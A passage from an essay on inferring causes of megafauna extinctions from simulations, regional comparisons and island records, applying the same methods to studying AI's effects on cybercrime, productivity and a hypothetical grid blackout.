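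Fordham and colleagues also report that climate change explained 52% of the variation in the mammoths' expected minimum numbers by 15,000 years ago, and 57% by 11,000 years ago. Lewontin's objection applies to these percentages because they describe differences among the 900 versions. If hunting had varied more among those versions, climate's share could have been smaller.

### Australia and the world

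A model's failed prediction can also be informative. *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna* (Bradshaw, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) modeled 13 extinct Australian species and eight living ones, including the emu and the common wombat. It estimated birth and death rates for the extinct species from body size and living relatives. If vulnerability determined the order of extinction, the most vulnerable species should have died out first.

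They tested seven scenarios. The simplest asked only whether heavier or slower-breeding species had died out earlier. In each of the other six, they gradually increased one kind of pressure:

- lower survival of young animals
- lower fertility
- lower survival at every age
- direct removal of animals, as by hunters
- more frequent mass die-offs
- more severe mass die-offs

At each level of pressure they ran the model 10,000 times and counted how often fewer than 50 females remained.

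Species with longer generations were usually more vulnerable, but the predicted order of extinction did not match the fossil record in any of the seven scenarios. Five of the eight living species were at least as vulnerable as most of the extinct ones. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people hunted all species indiscriminately and the most vulnerable died out first.

People may still have caused the extinctions. Hunters may have preferred large animals, and some species were harder to catch. Wombats could retreat into burrows, and red kangaroos could hop away faster than their extinct relatives, which probably walked. The extinction dates may also be too uncertain to show the order in which species died out. The model leaves out geography, competition between species, and the effects of predators on prey. It also applies each pressure separately, so it can't show whether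 hunting and climate change were deadlier together.

*Coupled climate-human drivers of Late Quaternary megafaunal decline* (Venugopal, Timmermann and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes a far larger model. It simulates about 2,000 species of land mammals, including humans, competing with and preying on one another across the whole world. The abstract concludes that the harsh climate at the height of the last ice age created favorable conditions for a decline, and that the spread of modern humans then played a crucial role in the extinction of mammoths, mastodons and giant sloths. It gives no figures and doesn't describe a run without people, so the size of that role remains unclear.

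### Different causes, same extinction

The main weakness of all these models is that different inputs can produce the same extinction. In the herd example, 200 kills a year and a halved habitat wiped out the herd in the 54th year. The herd would also have died out that year if the habitat had stayed the same and hunters had raised their kill to 345 a year. A researcher who knew only when the herd died out could fit either model perfectly, even though climate change is a but-for cause in the first and absent from the second.

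Modelers call this problem equifinality. More evidence about the same extinction can reduce it. After ten years, about 4,400 animals would remain in the halved habitat and about 6,000 in the full one. Even a rough estimate of the herd's size at that time, accurate to within a few hundred animals, could therefore show which model was wrong.

Ecologists use the same idea in pattern-oriented modeling. *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model* (Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm, 2012) describes this as using several patterns, observed at different scales, to design, test and calibrate a model. Many sets of inputs may give the right extinction date, but fewer will also give the right last refuge, rate of decline and fossil sites. The patterns need to be independent, because a second pattern that follows automatically from the first rules out no further sets of inputs.

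The four findings helped Fordham and colleagues narrow some inputs considerably. Only versions in which mammoths tolerated a fairly broad range of climates and never became very dense matched the evidence well. But the hunting rates in the best 900 versions were spread almost as widely as in the original 90,000, so the evidence did little to establish how heavily people hunted mammoths. Fordham and colleagues say that using several targets avoided equifinality, in which different inputs produce the same outcome, but they also acknowledge that different combinations of inputs fit the evidence closely and could lead to different interpretations. The 24% is therefore an average over many possible levels of hunting rather than the effect of a known level.

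In a similar model of the European bison, the evidence did constrain the role of hunting. *Millennial processes of population decline, range contraction and near extinction of the European bison* (2023) describes about five million versions of the model, of which the researchers kept the best 25. By 1850, the real bison survived only in the Caucasus and the Białowieża Forest. The researchers could reproduce that pattern only when they increased hunting after 1500.

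They then tested the 25 versions against evidence they had not used to choose them. This is a stricter test than checking the fit to the original data, because a model with enough adjustable inputs can often match the data used to select it. The simulated rate of decline agreed well with ancient DNA, and on average the versions placed bison at 3.3 of 5 additional historical sites.

The mammoth model also passed a test of this kind. In the model, mammoths survived on the Arctic mainland about 5,000 years longer than fossils alone had suggested. Other researchers then found mammoth DNA in Siberian sediment from about 3,900 years ago. This supports the model's account of where and when mammoths survived, but it is weaker support for the effect of hunting, because a model with the wrong amount of hunting might also leave mammoths in the Arctic.

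### Removing AI from a simulation

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares expected losses from cyberattacks with and without AI. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Multiplying these gives the expected yearly loss. The paper does this for three situations: attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and attackers whose AI could do every task in two tests of hacking ability.

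The best AI of the time raised the expected loss in seven of the nine models. It lowered the loss in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues think this was partly due to a flaw in how they obtained the estimates. For all nine models, they had a language model play five security experts and estimate the effects of AI. Nine human experts also made estimates for one model, ransomware attacks on small companies. Their estimates of the added risk were much higher than the language model's, sometimes more than ten times as high.

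This is a useful start, but it is a weaker test than the mammoth simulation. Fordham and colleagues discarded the versions that did not match the past, while nobody has yet checked the cyberattack models against a record of attacks with and without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Multiplying the four factors also means that doubling one doubles the loss, whatever the others are. A power grid does not work like that, because a grid that could normally survive losing a substation may not survive it in the heat.

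A model of an AI-related catastrophe would need to include such thresholds and all four combinations of AI and the other stressor, as in the table of risks for AI and war. In the runs without AI, modelers would have to remove it from defenders as well as attackers and replace it with whatever people would have used instead. If AI makes the other stressor more likely, modelers would have to choose whether to include that effect, as with climate and human migration, and they should report the results both ways.

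For the invented blackout, engineers could simulate the same attack on a hot day and a mild one, with the AI system and with ordinary hacking tools. They could keep only the versions of the grid model that reproduced the order in which equipment failed and the temperature of each transformer, and test those versions on an earlier heatwave. They would learn a good deal about the grid but much less about whether the attackers needed AI, so they should report a range of results for the blackout without AI.

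## What can comparisons between regions show?

Researchers can sometimes compare a place where a possible cause was present with one where it was absent, instead of simulating a world without it. Suppose two islands had the same animals and went through the same change in climate, but people reached only one of them. If the animals died out only on the island with people, climate change was not enough by itself, and the arrival of people probably made the difference. This comparison is called a natural experiment because the researchers did not choose which island people would settle.

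The comparison assumes that the islands are alike in everything else that affects the animals' survival. If people settled the smaller island, its animals may have been in more danger anyway. The comparison also assumes that events on one island don't affect the other. If hunters made summer trips to the "empty" island, its animals would decline too, and people would look less harmful than they were.

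### Losses in 229 regions

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared 229 regions on the continents, including whole countries, such as Uruguay, and parts of countries, such as Texas. They found 177 species of mammals weighing 10 kg or more that had disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. For each region, they calculated the share of large mammal species that had disappeared.

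They measured how much the average temperature and rainfall of each region changed between the height of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and today. They also estimated the "velocity" of the change, which is how fast an animal would have had to move to stay in the same climate. Animals on a plain have to travel much farther to do this than animals that can walk up a mountain.

They divided the world into three zones based on human history. In sub-Saharan Africa, animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors from the beginning. In most of Europe and Asia, they had met earlier human relatives, such as *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, long before modern humans came. In the Americas, Australia and Japan, modern humans were the first to arrive.

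Human history alone accounted for 64% of the variation in losses between regions, and the best combination of climate measures accounted for 20%. A model with both was only slightly better than human history alone. South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar changes in climate, but Uruguay lost 78% of its large mammals, while no region in sub-Saharan Africa lost more than 13%. This is the closest comparison in the data to the one between the two islands. Even in California, where the climate changed relatively little, 21 species (53% of the total) disappeared.

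The 64% is a share of variance, not the share of extinctions that people caused. Lewontin's objection therefore applies, and the share for human history would probably have been smaller if the study had left out Africa.

Sandom and colleagues also looked for synergy between climate and hunting. They argue that if a harsher climate had made hunting deadlier, the link between climate and losses should have been strongest where modern humans were the first to arrive. They found no link there. This is good evidence against a synergy that grows steadily with the severity of the climate, but weaker evidence against one with a threshold. Hunters who killed 200 animals a year from the imaginary herd would have wiped it out whether its habitat shrank by 30% or by 50%. If every region in the Americas had crossed such a threshold, the regions with the worst climate change would not have had greater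 losses than the others. But it is hard to believe that every region did, because California had losses even though its climate was fairly stable.

In the European and Asian zone, regions with larger temperature changes did lose more species. But those regions were mostly in the north, where the cold had kept earlier humans away. Northern animals may have suffered more because modern humans were the first skilled hunters many of them had met. This confounding leaves the role of climate in Eurasia uncertain.

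### The same places in earlier ice ages

Researchers can also compare a region with itself at an earlier time. Svenning and colleagues point to earlier ice ages, which show the effects of a changing climate before modern humans spread around the world. Elephants or their relatives lived in Europe continuously for about 18 million years and in North America for about 16 million. They survived every swing in climate until the last one, after which they disappeared from both continents.

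The comparison would fail if the last ice age had been unusually harsh. Svenning and colleagues report that the northern ice sheets had reached their greatest extent in earlier ice ages, some of which were also colder, and that rapid climate swings had been common for at least 1.5 million years. Earlier climate changes caused extinctions, for example of trees in Europe and of shellfish in the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, but they did not disproportionately affect large animals. The recent losses were worst among the largest species.

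This is strong evidence that climate change alone was not enough. It does not show that climate change was unnecessary, because people and a changing climate were both present during the last ice age, and the animals might have survived people in a stable climate. To test that, researchers need places where people arrived and the climate hardly changed. Some evidence comes from Australia, where the spores of fungi that grow on dung became much rarer about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. The drop is a sign that large plant-eaters had declined. Islands that people reached after the ice age are further cases.

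### Islands that people reached late

| Island | First known people | Last of the large animals | Other changes at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santarosae, now California's northern Channel Islands | About 12,900 years ago | Pygmy mammoths, about 12,700 years ago | Rapid warming and rising seas |
| St. Paul, Alaska | 1787 | Mammoths, about 5,600 years ago | Shrinking supplies of fresh water |
| Cuba and Hispaniola | About 7,000 to 4,000 years ago | Ground sloths, about 4,500 years ago | Climate and sea level much as today |
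| Wrangel Island, Siberia | About 3,600 years ago | Mammoths, about 4,000 years ago | Unknown |
| New Zealand | About 1280 AD | Moas (giant flightless birds), in the 15th century AD | Rats and dogs, which people brought, and deforestation |

The Caribbean gives the clearest evidence against climate as the cause of the extinctions. According to *Ancient DNA and high-resolution chronometry reveal a long-term human role*, the ground sloths of Cuba and Hispaniola outlived their mainland relatives by about 6,000 years. They survived the end of the ice age and died out only after people arrived. Steadman, Martin and colleagues (2005), in *Asynchronous extinction of late Quaternary sloths on continents and islands*, conclude that the end of the ice age cannot explain extinctions so far apart in time, and that the dates follow the arrival of people more closely. The sloths of Hispaniola did not run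 out of land either, since rising seas covered as little as 6% of the island, according to an estimate cited in *The bat community of Haiti and evidence for its long-term persistence*. However, *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* finds that the rise in Caribbean extinctions, though it largely overlaps with the arrival of people, may have begun slightly earlier.

In New Zealand, extinctions followed people's arrival much faster. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* dates the arrival of people and rats to about 1280, and *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens* places the extinction of the megafauna in the 15th century. The comparison shows the combined effect of settlement, including rats, dogs and fires, but cannot isolate the effect of hunting. Treating New Zealand's timetable as typical would also be a mistake. *Undiscovered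 bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* assumes that 75% of early bird extinctions on most other archipelagos happened within 200 years of people's arrival, but it bases that figure on New Zealand, so its dates are not further evidence that extinctions happened quickly.

Mammoths also died out on islands where nobody lived. *Timing and causes of mid-Holocene mammoth extinction on St. Paul Island, Alaska* finds no sign of people on the island until more than 5,000 years after the mammoths died out, and links the extinction to a shortage of fresh water. People therefore cannot have been a but-for cause of that extinction.

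The evidence from Wrangel Island is more ambiguous. Rising seas cut the island off about 10,000 years ago, and *Temporal dynamics of woolly mammoth genome erosion prior to extinction* (2024) reports that its mammoths lasted another 6,000 years. Marianne Dehasque, who led that study, says in USAGM's *Genome study deepens mystery of what doomed Earth's last mammoths* (2024) that people arrived only 400 years after the mammoths died out. That gap alone would prove little, since the typical error in estimating when people arrived was larger in Surovell's simulation. But Love Dalén, another researcher on the study, points out that hearths, tools and worked tusks would be easy to find, and that nobody has found any trace of people hunting the mammoths.

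Wrangel's mammoths may have survived so long because their habitat lasted, rather than because people stayed away. Mammoths lasted about as long on the Siberian mainland, and *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics* suggests that they did so because the cold, dry grassland they depended on had survived there. Wrangel also had only 200 to 300 mammoths, so one disease or one terrible season could have killed them all. This is a reason for caution about applying results from any small island to a continent.

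An island is useful as a natural experiment only if the suspected causes arrived at different times. On Santarosae, the effects of people and warming can't be separated. *Diets and environments of late pleistocene pygmy and Columbian mammoths* dates people and the last pygmy mammoths there to within about 200 years of each other, during a period of rapid warming, and reports no evidence of hunting.

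### Are there enough separate cases?

One objection is that the 229 regions are not independent tests. People spread through the Americas from one region to the next, and many of the same species disappeared from Texas and its neighbors. Sandom and colleagues adjusted for this with a model that linked each region to its four nearest neighbors, and the association with human history remained. But even with this adjustment, the comparison covers only a few continents.

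Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) gives the losses by continent for genera of mammals above 44 kg:

| Continent | Genera lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Eurasia | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| North America | 34 of 47 | 72% |
| South America | 50 of 60 | 83% |
| Australia | 14 of 16 | 88% |

Losses were lowest in Africa, where humans had lived longest, and next lowest in Eurasia. If the ranking were random, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of these two continents having the lowest losses in that order. This is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than an analysis of 229 regions might seem to provide. The result can also depend on the method. *Quantitative global analysis of the role of climate and people* (2012) compared the timing of extinctions on five landmasses and found that models with both human arrival and climate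 explained the pattern best.

Svenning and colleagues reply partly with other kinds of evidence. They cite a genetic study of 139 living species of large mammals, more than 90% of which declined severely in prehistory. The declines began between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, at different times in different parts of the world, and were worse for larger animals. These species add many cases, although they live on the same few continents.

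Another objection is that the climate measures are too coarse. They compare the height of the ice age with today, so they miss sudden swings in between, such as the Younger Dryas. They also leave out the period before the height of the ice age, when most of Australia's extinctions happened. Sandom and colleagues repeated the analysis with the change from the previous warm period, about 130,000 years ago, to the height of the ice age, and found even less support for climate. This answers the point about Australia fairly well. But the new measure also compares only two dates, so it would still miss a disastrous thousand years between them in a region whose climate was the same at both.

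People had hunted in Africa for longer than anywhere else, yet it lost the fewest large animals. The usual explanation is that African animals evolved alongside humans and adapted as human hunters slowly became more skilled, while animals elsewhere first met humans who were already expert hunters. If so, we can't assume that the continents were otherwise alike, because their animals differed. Comparing Africa with South America would then show the effect of hunting on inexperienced animals rather than the effect of hunting in general.

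A critic could also call this an excuse that protects the overkill hypothesis from its worst counterexample. Svenning and colleagues admit that nobody knows what form the adaptation took, though they note that animals under heavy hunting today tend to become smaller and breed faster. They also suggest that Africa may have lost its most vulnerable species much earlier. Giant tortoises, which are easy to catch, fit that suggestion. The largest disappeared first from Africa, then from mainland Eurasia, then from Australia and the Americas, and last from many islands, which is the order in which humans and their relatives reached those places. This pattern supports the explanation better than the survival of Africa's elephants does, because the explanation was meant to account for that survival.

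### When Italy blocked ChatGPT

To study AI in the same way, researchers need places that had access to it and similar places that did not. Such a comparison was possible for about four weeks in April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, over privacy concerns while neighboring countries still had access.

Economists usually analyze such an event with a method called difference-in-differences:

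effect = (Italy during the ban − Italy before) − (other countries during the ban − other countries before)

Suppose Italian programmers published 100 pieces of code a day before the ban and 96 during it, while French programmers went from 100 to 102. The estimated effect of the ban is Italy's change minus France's, or −4 − 2 = −6 pieces a day. This estimate assumes that output would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the ban, even if their levels of output differed. Researchers call this assumption parallel trends. They can check whether the trends were parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it.

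Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, applied the method to more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared Italy with Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it began. On a typical day, about 23% of users produced something. The ban had no significant effect on that figure overall, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their software. Output rose among less experienced programmers, perhaps because they no longer spent time on the chatbot's mistakes. The researchers also ran the analysis on two periods without a ban and found no similar effect.

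In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied the same ban and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. They argue that a few days are too short to see the effect, because software projects go through long cycles of design, coding and testing. That is plausible, but the studies also used different comparison countries and measured output differently, so the length of the period may not fully explain why their results differ. Kreitmeir and Raschky's results also changed between versions of their study. The first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported a sizable but short-lived fall in output.

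The ban also left Italians with ways to keep using AI. Searches for software that hides a user's location jumped in Italy within days, and other AI tools, including GitHub's coding assistant, remained legal. If ChatGPT raised output by 10% and half of its Italian users got around the ban, the comparison would show a fall of only about 5%. Bonabi and colleagues tested for such workarounds and concluded that they had little effect on the results. Still, either study can at most estimate the effect of making one chatbot harder to use for a month, a much smaller change than removing AI.

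### A tool that reached Australia late

Companies create natural experiments when they release a product in some countries before others. In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions with AI. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before Australia. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the trends in those three countries with the trends in Australia in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025).

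With the tool, the typical petition became 54 words (49%) longer, and petitions grew more alike but not more successful. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, but the range of uncertainty ran from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3, so there may have been no change. Studies of AI and cyberattacks should also measure both the text and its results, because AI could make fraudulent emails longer and more polished without making more people fall for them.

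The design's strengths include parallel trends in Australia and the other countries before the release, and launch dates confirmed by the company. People in every country could already use other chatbots, which is a problem for most studies of AI, but Corpus and colleagues found similar levels of such use in Australia and the other countries before the release. Their result is therefore the effect of adding a convenient tool where AI was already available, and it does not show how petitions would have fared without AI.

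### Why few places are untouched

AI spread across the world in a few years, whereas people took thousands of years to spread from Siberia to New Zealand, which gave paleoecologists staggered arrival dates to compare. ChatGPT was available in most of the world from its release in November 2022 and, according to Kreitmeir and Raschky, had about 100 million weekly users a year later. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) found AI-assisted text from consumers, companies and international organizations. Poorer countries started later, but *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) cites evidence that use there has expanded dramatically in the past year. The countries that blocked ChatGPT, such as North Korea and Iran, make poor comparisons because they differ from the rest in so many other ways.

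When no region is untouched by AI, researchers may simply compare the world before and after AI arrived. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) includes one such comparison, which found that weekly counts of cybercrime jumped by 1.12 million after generative AI became publicly available. This method can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new criminal group or a better system for reporting crimes.

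A better approach is to compare activities that AI affects to different degrees. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) compares courses in which students could easily use AI to do their work with courses in which they could not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Someone studying cybercrime could similarly compare email fraud with laptop theft. But this would show only how much more AI had affected one than the other, so if AI had increased both equally, the estimated effect would be zero.

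Harm that crosses borders violates the other assumption, that events in one place do not affect another. The criminals who blacked out the city could have been working from abroad, so a ban on AI in their victims' country would not have stopped them. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks on each country's power grid from 10 a year to 20, whether or not that country allows AI. A comparison between countries with and without AI would show 20 attacks a year in each, wrongly suggesting that AI had no effect. Researchers would do better to compare the places where attackers live, if they could identify those places. A catastrophe that struck the whole world would leave no unaffected region for comparison.

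Investigators could still compare a place with its own past, as paleoecologists do with earlier ice ages. If the city had kept its power through several equally severe heatwaves before the attack, the heat was probably not enough to cause the blackout by itself. But investigators would have to allow for the two transformers being newer then.

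## When is a combination of causes a testable explanation?

Comparisons between places can suggest that two causes both mattered without showing how they combined. Someone who says that people and climate change both killed off the megafauna may mean that each did so in different places, with drought killing the animals in one valley and hunters killing them in the next. They may also mean that each cause added its own damage to the same populations. The term "synergy" applies only to a third possibility, that one cause made the other more harmful, as when a smaller habitat left the imaginary herd unable to replace the animals that hunters killed.

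Suppose a region is half dry and half wet, with 1,000 animals in each half. The table shows how many would die under each claim.

| Claim | Part of the region | Drought only | People only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different places | Dry half | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Different places | Wet half | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Added damage | Each half | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Synergy | Each half | 200 | 200 | 800 |

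If drought and people acted in different places, each alone would kill an average of 200 animals per half, and the two together would kill an average of 400. The averages would be the same if each cause had added its damage everywhere, so a researcher has to look at the dry and wet halves separately to tell these claims apart. Synergy would be visible even in the averages, because the two causes together would kill 800 animals, twice the sum of their separate effects.

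The claims also differ in how many animals a hunting ban would save when both causes are present. If the causes acted in different places, a ban would save 400 animals in the wet half and none in the dry half. If their damage added up, it would save 200 in each half, and if there was synergy, 600 in each half. "Both causes mattered" fits every row of the table, so it predicts very little until someone specifies which row they mean.

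### Four explanations for Madagascar

Madagascar lost its giant lemurs, elephant birds, hippopotamuses and giant tortoises mostly within the last 2,000 years. The island has both wet and very dry regions, and people there lived first by foraging and later by farming and herding, so researchers can compare several combinations of climate and human activity. Godfrey, Klukkert and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar*, reviewed the evidence for four hypotheses:

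- **Overkill:** hunters wiped out animals that had no experience of people, soon after first reaching the island.
- **Aridification:** drought was the main cause.
- **Synergy:** climate change and human activity caused the extinctions together.
- **Subsistence shift:** foragers did little harm, and the collapse came when people began farming and herding.

Under the subsistence shift hypothesis, farmers and herders cleared and burned the forest, and their populations grew. They also hunted more. Herders can live off their cattle if the wild animals run out, so they have less reason to limit their hunting than foragers, who depend on wild animals.

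The paleoecologist David Burney proposed the synergy hypothesis in 1997, and he and his colleagues later gave it a definite sequence:

1. Before people arrived, drought weakened the populations of large plant-eaters.
2. Hunters caused those populations to collapse in the first half of the first millennium AD.
3. Over the following centuries, plants that the animals would have eaten built up and fed natural fires.
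4. Farmers and herders brought in cattle and sheep only after the collapse.

This version is much easier to prove wrong than the general claim that climate and people acted together. It fails if the vegetation changed before the animals declined, or if cattle arrived before the collapse.

To date the collapse, researchers looked for the time when the proportion of extinct species among the dated bones changed most sharply. That change came about 1,100 years ago in the southwest and about 1,000 years ago in the northwest. Foragers had left stone tools in a northern rock shelter more than 4,000 years ago. If that date is right, people lived on the island for about 3,000 years before the collapse. Godfrey and colleagues reject overkill for that reason.

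However, estimates of when people arrived range from more than 10,000 years ago to just over 1,000. Critics of the early dates attribute the supposed butchery marks on older bones to natural processes or careless excavation. If the critics are right, people and farming arrived at nearly the same time, and the delay that counts against overkill disappears. A recent excavation weakens their case. It uncovered hippo thighbones with chop marks like those on the disputed bones, and new dates put some of the disputed bones at about 3,500 and 1,600 years old.

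### The wetter and drier zones

In the wetter zones, populations of large animals collapsed without a drought. Stalagmites in Anjohibe cave, in the northwest, preserve a chemical record of rainfall and vegetation. Between 1,100 and 1,000 years ago, grass rapidly replaced trees around the cave while rainfall hardly changed. Farming villages had appeared in northern Madagascar about 1,300 years ago, so people clearing and burning the forest are a much better explanation than climate. Drought may still explain why hippos disappeared from the area around Anjohibe more than 2,000 years ago, after several dry spells that could have dried up the smaller streams.

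The evidence there also counts against Burney's sequence. Lake mud contains charcoal from fires and the spores of a fungus that grows on dung, so it can show whether fires increased after large animals became rarer. At most of the lakes in the wetter zones, fires increased only after farming arrived. At Lake Komango, fires increased before farming arrived, but the spores had not declined first.

In the driest zone, rainfall fell sharply about 1,700 years ago, and a severe drought lasted from about 1,600 to 900 years ago. At two sites, Belo-sur-Mer and Andolonomby, the dung spores declined, fires increased one or two centuries later, and livestock arrived later still. Burney's hypothesis predicts this order. But at Andolonomby trees became scarcer as the drought set in, and another lake turned salty at about the same time. The habitat was therefore already changing before the animals disappeared,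 and Godfrey and colleagues think drought better explains the animals' early decline.

That explanation fits Andolonomby better than Belo-sur-Mer, where the spores declined about 1,900 years ago, two centuries before the sharp drop in rainfall. The region had been drying gradually for much longer, so drought could still have caused the decline, but the timing supports this less.

Drought alone probably did not drive the animals extinct, because the same species had survived earlier droughts that were as bad or worse. Godfrey and colleagues argue that farming and herding drove them extinct, in the dry zone as well as the wet ones. As water became scarce, wild animals, people, cattle and hunting dogs all had to use the same places. Butchered bones of the large animals from about 1,200 to 1,000 years ago are concentrated near water. Bones at these sites from 800 years ago onward come only from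 species that still exist.

### How did the causes combine in Madagascar?

Drought began the decline only in the driest zone, while farming and herding began it elsewhere. In the driest zone, both causes acted on the same animals. The account of crowded water holes describes synergy, since drought would have made hunters and herders more harmful. But farming and herding also wiped out the remaining animals where there was no drought, so they might have done the same in the driest zone even without drought.

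One way to test for synergy would be to compare how fast the animals declined after herders arrived in each region. If drought made herders more harmful, the decline in the drier region should have been faster than expected from the separate effects of drought and herding. The existing dates are probably too imprecise for this test. They are also unevenly distributed, with about 80% of the roughly 500 dates for extinct animals coming from the drier region, where bone survives better. More than half of the places where people reported seeing late survivors are in the wetter region, so some animals may have lasted longer there than the dated bones suggest.

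Godfrey and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the basic form of the synergy hypothesis but only weakly supports Burney's sequence. The basic form is only the claim that natural and human causes together produced the extinctions. That could be true under any of the three meanings, so confirming it does not establish synergy in the stricter sense.

In Madagascar, what people did mattered more than whether they were present. Researchers who recorded only people's presence would find 3,000 years with little effect, followed by a collapse, and might conclude that people were harmless or that their arrival had an unexplained delayed effect. But farming also allowed the population to grow, so the evidence cannot fully separate the effect of a new way of life from the effect of having more people.

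### An "interaction" in southeastern Australia

The word "interaction" in a title does not always mean synergy. In *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns*, Saltré and colleagues mapped when large animals disappeared from southeastern Australia and when people arrived. They began with 2,138 records of extinct animals and 6,349 archaeological records, and kept only the most reliable dates. They then estimated both times for each square of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, giving nearby dates more weight and correcting for missing first and last traces.

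They then worked out the compass direction in which each event spread from square to square. Finally, they compared statistical models that used people's arrival and five measures of climate, such as rainfall and the availability of fresh water, to explain the losses. They tried 60 models for the squares where people and large animals had overlapped, and none explained when the animals disappeared. The best model of direction combined the direction people spread with the directions in which rainfall and fresh water changed, and it explained about 81% of the variation.

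Adding interactions between these factors did not improve Saltré and colleagues' model, so they describe the effect of people and fresh water as additive. In the squares that people reached only after the animals had gone, climate measures explained the timing. "Both causes mattered" therefore has two meanings in their results, since climate acted without people in some places and people and climate each added something in the rest.

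Yet the mechanism they propose would be a form of synergy. They suggest that people and animals relied on the same scarce water, so hunting and competition were concentrated around it. The model cannot be used to test this, because it explains the direction in which losses spread rather than the number of deaths. Hunting could have been twice as deadly near water holes without changing that direction. The researchers also looked for interactions only among the factors in the best additive model, so they could have missed a factor that mattered only in combination with another.

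The evidence that people contributed is stronger than the evidence for any particular climate mechanism. When Saltré and colleagues allowed climate to act with a delay of 1,000 to 5,000 years, plant growth replaced rainfall and fresh water in the best model, but the spread of people stayed in it every time. However, if people's arrival set off the losses, one might expect animals to have disappeared earlier where people arrived earlier, and the models of timing found no such pattern. The researchers conclude that people were an additional stressor rather than a "super predator". In 2016, they had rejected climate as the primary cause for Australia as a whole, so they found a larger role for climate when they studied a smaller area in more detail.

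### Is "both" a way to avoid choosing?

Scientific American's *The Problem with Ice Age Overkill* describes a compromise view, in which climate change destabilized ecosystems and so made human activity more damaging. A critic could say that this view runs no risk of being proved wrong, because evidence for either cause seems to support it. Svenning and colleagues give a stronger reason for suspicion. The climate changed continually during this period, so an extinction in any one region and short span of time will probably coincide with some change in climate. Adding climate to a human explanation will therefore often seem to improve it.

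They also argue that any explanation must cover the whole event, including its staggered timing and the disproportionate loss of the largest animals. An explanation for one species, such as the loss of the mammoth's cold grassland, is acceptable only if it generalizes. They read the global comparisons as showing little or no interaction between people and climate, though those comparisons could miss an interaction that appears only past a threshold.

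*The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* reports a survey of 91 archaeologists at a 2012 conference, in which 82% attributed the North American extinctions to several causes. Those who chose a single cause all chose climate change. The paper criticizes the overkill model, which attributes the extinctions to human hunting, for relying on untested assumptions. Flightless island birds had little experience of predators, but mammoths and horses had lived with large carnivores. To explain how hunters could wipe out island birds and mammoths with equal ease, the model's supporters assume that people hunted so efficiently that the mammoths' and horses' defenses were useless.

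Archaeologists who gave the same answer in the survey may still disagree about what happened. One who thinks that hunters killed the mammoths and drought killed the sloths would give the same answer as one who thinks that drought made hunting deadlier.

The first of these views is close to what Broughton and Weitzel found in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*. Nine cases with three possible verdicts each allow 19,683 sets of verdicts, so a researcher who could choose freely would always find one that fit. Broughton and Weitzel avoided this problem by stating what pattern of dates each explanation predicted. But their rule for "both" does not distinguish added damage from synergy.

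An explanation is testable when its supporters specify a result that would count against it. A single cause is not necessarily easier to test than a combination. The shortage of kill sites, for example, fits both a very rapid overkill and extinction by climate change. Burney and his colleagues specified such a result for a combination of causes, and most of the sites in the wetter zones counted against that combination.

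### Four predictions about attacks on power grids

The same approach applies to the blackout. Suppose investigators have records of many attacks on similar power grids by similar groups. The groups used either AI or ordinary hacking tools, and they attacked during either heatwaves or mild weather. The table gives invented predictions for the number of citywide blackouts per 100 attacks.

| Explanation | Mild weather, ordinary tools | Mild weather, AI | Heatwave, ordinary tools | Heatwave, AI |
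|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Heat alone | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Both added | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
| AI amplified the heat | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 |

If only AI matters, the weather should make no difference, and if only heat matters, it should make no difference whether the attackers used AI. If both matter, their effects could add up, or AI could amplify the effect of the heat. The predictions of these last two explanations differ only for attacks with AI during a heatwave, so studies of AI in mild weather and of heatwaves without AI can't distinguish them, however large the studies are. Testing Bales's polycrisis model, in which AI's harms amplify one another, would require a similar comparison for each pair of harms.

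Investigators should also decide in advance how many cases they need. If the effects add, each attack with AI during a heatwave has a 30% chance of causing a blackout. Five such attacks would then have a 16% chance of causing three or more blackouts, which investigators could easily mistake for amplification.

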